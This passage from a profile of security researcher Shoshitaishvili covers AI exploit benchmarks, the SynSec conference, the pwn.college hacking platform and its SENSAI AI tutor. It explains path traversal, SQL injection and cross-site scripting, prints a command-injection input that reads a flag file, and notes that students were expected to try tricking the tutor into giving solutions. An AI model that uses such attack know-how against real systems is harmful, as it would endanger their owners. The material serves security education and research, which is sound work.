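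Shellphish published a guide to running ARTIPHISHELL locally, which puts it ahead of some rivals. But anyone who follows it has to deal with 53 separately built software packages, plus the databases and message system that connect them. Chin and colleagues built a common platform to solve this problem, moved Team Atlanta's system onto it and found ten new bugs in open-source projects. They did not test ARTIPHISHELL this way.

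The clearest later use is a company, also called Artiphishell, which Gibbs and Dresel founded and which had raised about $1.5 million by March 2026. It works on a narrower problem than the contest did. Companies have scanners that produce thousands of warnings, most of them unimportant. Artiphishell's software tries to reproduce each reported flaw and writes a patch if it succeeds. In one test, Gibbs said, it reproduced about 50 of 1,000 warnings. Gibbs is chief executive of the company, which is a student's spin-off rather than Shoshitaishvili's own.

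### Testing what AI can do

Shoshitaishvili has also worked on measuring the abilities of AI models. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is meant to measure knowledge in a language model that could help someone cause serious harm. It is also meant to help reduce that knowledge through "unlearning", which means changing a trained model so that it no longer has the knowledge. He is one of more than 40 authors, and the work dates from an earlier generation of models.

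*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) addresses a more practical question, whether an AI agent can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. The older methods that he and his colleagues rebuilt on angr had been weakest at this step. He wrote the paper with 15 others, mostly from outside his usual circle, including Nicholas Carlini and Dawn Song.

*AIJon* (Vadayath, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is much closer to his own research, and he is its last author, a place that usually goes to a senior researcher. *AIJon* automates writing annotations for fuzzing, which are notes in a program's code that define what the fuzzer treats as progress. In the number puzzle from *Driller*, an annotation could let AFL detect that it was getting closer to the answer. People have usually had to write annotations by hand. ARTIPHISHELL's team was one of three in the AI Cyber Challenge to explore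 advanced fuzzing methods of this kind, so *AIJon* probably grew out of that work.

Other papers from 2026 study AI agents in more routine tasks. *Build-Bench* tests whether they can compile open-source software, a necessary step before fuzzing it. *Decompiling the Synergy* examines how people and language models work together to understand binaries, a question HaCRS had addressed in a different form nine years earlier.

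### What he says about AI

His fullest recent statement on AI is in ASU News' *When hackers are no longer human* (2026), an article about SynSec, a conference he and Doupé organised with colleagues. "Like it or not, agentic AI is here," he said. He argued that attackers will use it without hesitation, so academic researchers who don't study it will fall behind. He thinks the open question is how quickly and rigorously they can understand its effects on security.

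The organisers scheduled SynSec for 22 and 23 October 2026 in Scottsdale, Arizona, and designed it as an experiment. Papers in the main track had to list an AI as first author and document what the AI and the humans had each done. A committee of AI reviewers would judge the submissions, and a "shadow" committee of human experts would read the same papers for comparison. The organisers planned to publish the AI reviewers' reasoning along with the accepted papers.

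The human committee is an imperfect benchmark for the experiment, so a disagreement between the two committees would not by itself show which was right. Shoshitaishvili had helped study peer review in computer security for a 2022 paper, whose title quotes an expert's view of the system: "Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system".

He said that as AI takes on more of the work, the role of human researchers "may shift from direct problem-solving to orchestration ...". That would nearly reverse the roles in HaCRS, with AI systems doing more of the detailed work while people decide what to investigate and check the results.

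## How does he teach people to hack, and does it work?

Much of Shoshitaishvili's research automates hacking, but he also trains people to do it by hand, mainly through pwn.college, a free website where learners break into small practice programs. "Pwn" is hacker slang for taking control of a system.

### What a learner does

When a learner starts a challenge, a Linux workspace opens in the browser within seconds, with a code editor, a command line and security tools already installed. Nelson and Shoshitaishvili (2024) explain in *DOJO* that each workspace is a container, an isolated compartment on a shared server. It holds the challenge program and a file called /flag, which the program can open but the learner can't. The learner has to make the program reveal the flag, then submit it on the website for credit.

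Every learner gets a different flag for each challenge, so the site can detect when someone submits a friend's. In a separate practice mode, learners have full control of the machine and can inspect the program as it runs, but the flag is a dummy. Once an attack works there, they repeat it in the normal mode.

Recorded lectures introduce each group of challenges. The courses are called dojos, after the halls where people practise martial arts. Everyone starts with a white belt and earns the others by finishing the core courses in order. On 5 December 2026, pwn.college's *pwn.dojos* listed 386 challenges in four introductory courses and 525 in the four that count towards belts. The belts are real and embroidered, but the team posts them only to people who have reached blue. Everyone else must collect theirs in person, at Arizona State or a security conference.

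### One topic, challenge by challenge

The web security challenges, for example, build on one another. pwn.college's *Web Security*, the challenge list from a summer 2024 course, starts with path traversal. A website lets visitors request files from one folder, but in a Linux file path, two dots mean "the folder above". A visitor who adds them can leave that folder and read files the site's owner never meant to share.

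The next challenges cover command injection, and *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026) prints one in full. A web page lists the contents of any folder the visitor names by adding the name to the Linux command `ls -l`. A semicolon in Linux ends one command and starts another, so if the visitor enters `/; cat /flag`, the server lists the main folder and then prints the flag. The instructions refer back to the dots in path traversal and an earlier lesson on chaining commands, but learners have to work out the attack themselves.

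After a challenge on getting around a login, the same mistake appears in database queries, which websites often write in a language called SQL. Learners exploit it first to log in without a password, then to extract data, and then to do so without knowing how the database is organised. In the "blind" version, the site doesn't display the data, so learners have to infer it from how the site behaves. Later challenges use cross-site scripting, in which the attacker's text runs as code in another visitor's browser.

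Most of these challenges have much the same flaw, which is that a program mixes a stranger's text with its own instructions. A learner who understands the semicolon therefore understands most of the idea behind the database attacks.

### From one class to an open website

Shoshitaishvili and Connor Nelson, then his doctoral student, started pwn.college in 2018 for an advanced Arizona State course. According to the site's project notes, the founders bought the domain name and wrote the first assignment in a Tempe coffee shop the night before the first lecture. Doupé suggested teaching hacking like a sport, by drilling the basics until they become automatic.

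Shoshitaishvili wrote the original curriculum and Nelson put it on the website. In 2024, pwn.college listed the two as its creators, but ASU News' *New ASU institute to create national cybersecurity hub* also lists Doupé. Nelson is first author of both 2024 papers about the platform and wrote his dissertation on it, so the platform is at least as much his work as Shoshitaishvili's.

The advanced course typically has 100 to 150 students. Their whole grade comes from the challenges, and many report spending 20 to 30 hours a week on them, according to Nelson, Wasinger and colleagues (2026), in *Open Cybersecurity Education*.

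When the pandemic closed campuses in 2020, the team opened the site to everyone. Nelson argued for lecturing on Twitch, a streaming service popular with gamers, instead of Zoom, and for answering questions on Discord, a chat service. Shoshitaishvili told Arizona State University that some people who were terrified of asking a question in class would "ask on Twitch all day long". The team kept using both services after students returned.

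In autumn 2022 the university adopted the method for its introductory security course, which every computer science undergraduate has to take. The course has about 600 to 1,000 students each term, and many need more guidance than students who chose the subject.

### Why he teaches attack

Shoshitaishvili argues that people defend a system better once they know how to break into it. He said in ASU News' *ASU's cybersecurity dojo* (2021) that martial arts students learn how attacks work as well as how to block them. In ASU News' *DEF CON Academy looks to serve, build community*, he says plenty of people can tell you to lock your door, but few understand how someone could defeat the lock.

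Shoshitaishvili largely agrees with the objection that hacking contests are too hard for teaching beginners. He recalls that the difficulty curve was "basically vertical", and that before Arizona State he believed security could be learned but not taught. To address this, he and Nelson split complicated attacks into small steps, spread over about 400 challenges (Nelson and Shoshitaishvili, 2024, *PWN The Learning Curve*). Some versions of a challenge also guide learners through what the program is doing, so beginners can work on the problem before mastering the tools. When many people give up at the same point, the team adds another step.

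Another worry is that free hacking lessons could help criminals. Nelson, Wasinger and colleagues address a narrower concern, that an open course will attract spam, bad advice and abuse. They report that such incidents were very rare, and that in almost every semester the most helpful person on Discord was an outside volunteer. These findings don't show what people do with their skills afterwards.

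Because pwn.college is open, students can find many solutions in its years of recorded lectures and public questions. Those in the required course were especially likely to copy them. The team has removed or shortened some videos that gave too much away. It also asks learners not to publish solutions, though it admits that it can't enforce this.

### How many people use it, and how far do they get?

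In March 2024 the site had nearly 14,000 registered users in 145 countries. By November 2025 more than 50,000 people had solved at least one challenge, about a tenth of them from Arizona State's courses. ACE Institute, the university's center for cybersecurity education, says more than a dozen universities teach with the site.

Nelson and colleagues report the time between each person's first and latest solved challenge, but not how many people finish a course. That time was over 90 days for more than 13,500 people, or about 27%, and over a year for 3,833, or about 8%. But someone who solved only two challenges, 13 months apart, would count towards the second figure.

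The December 2026 course list also gives the number of people "hacking" in each course, presumably those with a workspace open at that moment:

| Course, in the recommended order | Challenges | People hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Start Here | 10 | 76 |
| Linux Luminarium | 128 | 229 |
| Computing 101 | 132 | 129 |
| Playing With Programs | 116 | 39 |
| Intro to Cybersecurity | 183 | 113 |
| Program Security | 159 | 27 |
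| System Security | 93 | 12 |
| Software Exploitation | 90 | 12 |

This is a snapshot, not a completion rate, but it fits the expected pattern of many beginners and few advanced learners.

Better data exist for enrolled students. Tompkins and colleagues followed 309 students through the introductory course in spring 2025. The students averaged about 81% in the first module, on the Linux command line, about 56% in reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), and 60% in the final module, on attacking binaries.

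It is harder to say whether the method teaches better than the alternatives. Nelson and Shoshitaishvili surveyed 200 users of the workspace, and most preferred it to setting up their own computers. The preference was stronger among women (94%) than men (71%), but only about 18 women answered. Švábenský, Vykopal and Čeleda (2019), in *What Are Cybersecurity Education Papers About?*, reviewed 71 papers from two education conferences and found that most evaluations also relied on students' opinions.

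The most impressive result is that students in a follow-on course found previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. But people who sign up for such a course are probably among the strongest students, and nobody has compared them with similar students who learned another way. Nelson, Wasinger and colleagues say that their observations are not controlled experiments.

### SENSAI, the AI tutor

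Learners who get stuck can also ask SENSAI, an AI tutor built into the workspace. Nelson, Doupé and Shoshitaishvili explain in *SENSAI* (2025) that each question goes to a language model along with the challenge description, the learner's recent command-line activity and the files they have edited. The team told the model to ask guiding questions rather than give answers. The model doesn't have the solutions, because the team assumed that security students would try to trick it into revealing them.

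Seeing the learner's screen can help SENSAI a lot. One learner pasted in an error message but left out the line that identified the error. SENSAI could see that line in the terminal and explain the problem, while an experienced volunteer on Discord missed it. But in another session, SENSAI invented a simplified set of system calls that the workspace didn't have.

In about a year, 2,742 people used SENSAI at a total cost of $1,979, or 72 cents each. When learners kept working between messages, half of the sessions led to a solution within about four minutes of the last message, compared with more than seven minutes when SENSAI had no work to analyze. The authors attribute the difference to the extra context, but people who are changing their code may already be closer to solving the problem.

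They also found that the median time from first asking for help to solving the challenge was 23 minutes with SENSAI and 1 hour 43 minutes on Discord. They acknowledge that people may have taken harder questions to Discord, sometimes after SENSAI had failed. In a survey of 42 volunteers, 78% said SENSAI was useful.

### Did the tutor improve results?

Tompkins and colleagues, including Shoshitaishvili, Nelson and Doupé, ran a much larger study. Of the 720 students in the course, 309 took part, and they sent SENSAI 142,526 messages about 383 challenges. Students asked outright for a solution in only 3.5% of the messages.

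The researchers sorted the conversations into three styles. Short conversations had at most three student messages. In longer "proactive" ones, students mostly asked specific questions about their own attempts. In "reactive" ones, they tended to start out confused, then repeatedly paste in code and errors for the tutor to interpret.

| Style | Share of conversations | Challenges completed |
|---|---|---|
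| Short | 53.7% | 94.6% |
| Proactive | 22.5% | 90.7% |
| Reactive | 23.8% | 87.5% |

Short conversations probably did best because those students needed only one small thing. The gap between proactive and reactive conversations grew from less than one percentage point in the first module to 14.3 points in the last, but it wasn't statistically significant in any single module. Much of the gap seems to reflect differences between students. When the researchers compared each student's proactive conversations with their reactive ones, the difference was only about 1.3 points.

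The most important result, reported in an appendix, is that students who had at least two conversations with SENSAI during a module got practically the same grades as those who had one or none. Students chose whether to use the tutor, and those who were struggling may have asked for more help, so this result doesn't prove that the tutor was useless. But it is a good reason not to treat faster solutions as evidence of better learning.

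Students were also less enthusiastic than the earlier volunteers. About half said the tutor helped them understand concepts or complete challenges, and 57% stopped using it or used it less during the semester, most often because it was bad at harder challenges. Among those who could compare it with human teaching assistants, 58% found it worse for understanding concepts. Its main advantage was that it was always available. SENSAI ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so a current model might do better on the later modules.

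### DEF CON Academy and a national institute

Shoshitaishvili's public roles have also moved from contests to teaching. While in the Order of the Overflow, he ran the DEF CON contest with Doupé and Bao, which meant building the software that the finalists attacked.

After he stopped running the contest, he wanted to do something for the many people at DEF CON who were not ready to compete. Jeff Moss, the convention's founder, approved his proposal for DEF CON Academy, a training area based on pwn.college. It opened in August 2025 with laptops, beginners' talks and more than 20 Arizona State students to help. ASU News estimates that 2,500 people took part and says that attendees solved more than 1,300 challenges. That is about one challenge for every two participants, so many probably came mainly for the talks.

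In 2024, he and his colleagues at the Center for Cybersecurity and Trusted Foundations set up the American Cybersecurity Education Institute with a two-year, $4.5 million grant from DARPA. Dakota State University joined as a founding partner and planned to use the institute's resources to develop college-credit courses for high school students.

The institute also planned a master's degree in cybersecurity that would enrol its first students in the 2025–26 academic year. Arizona State was still running a graduate security course on pwn.college in autumn 2026, but that doesn't show that the degree opened. The institute's website was still online in August 2026, around the time a two-year grant from 2024 would have ended, which is weak evidence that the institute has found money to continue.
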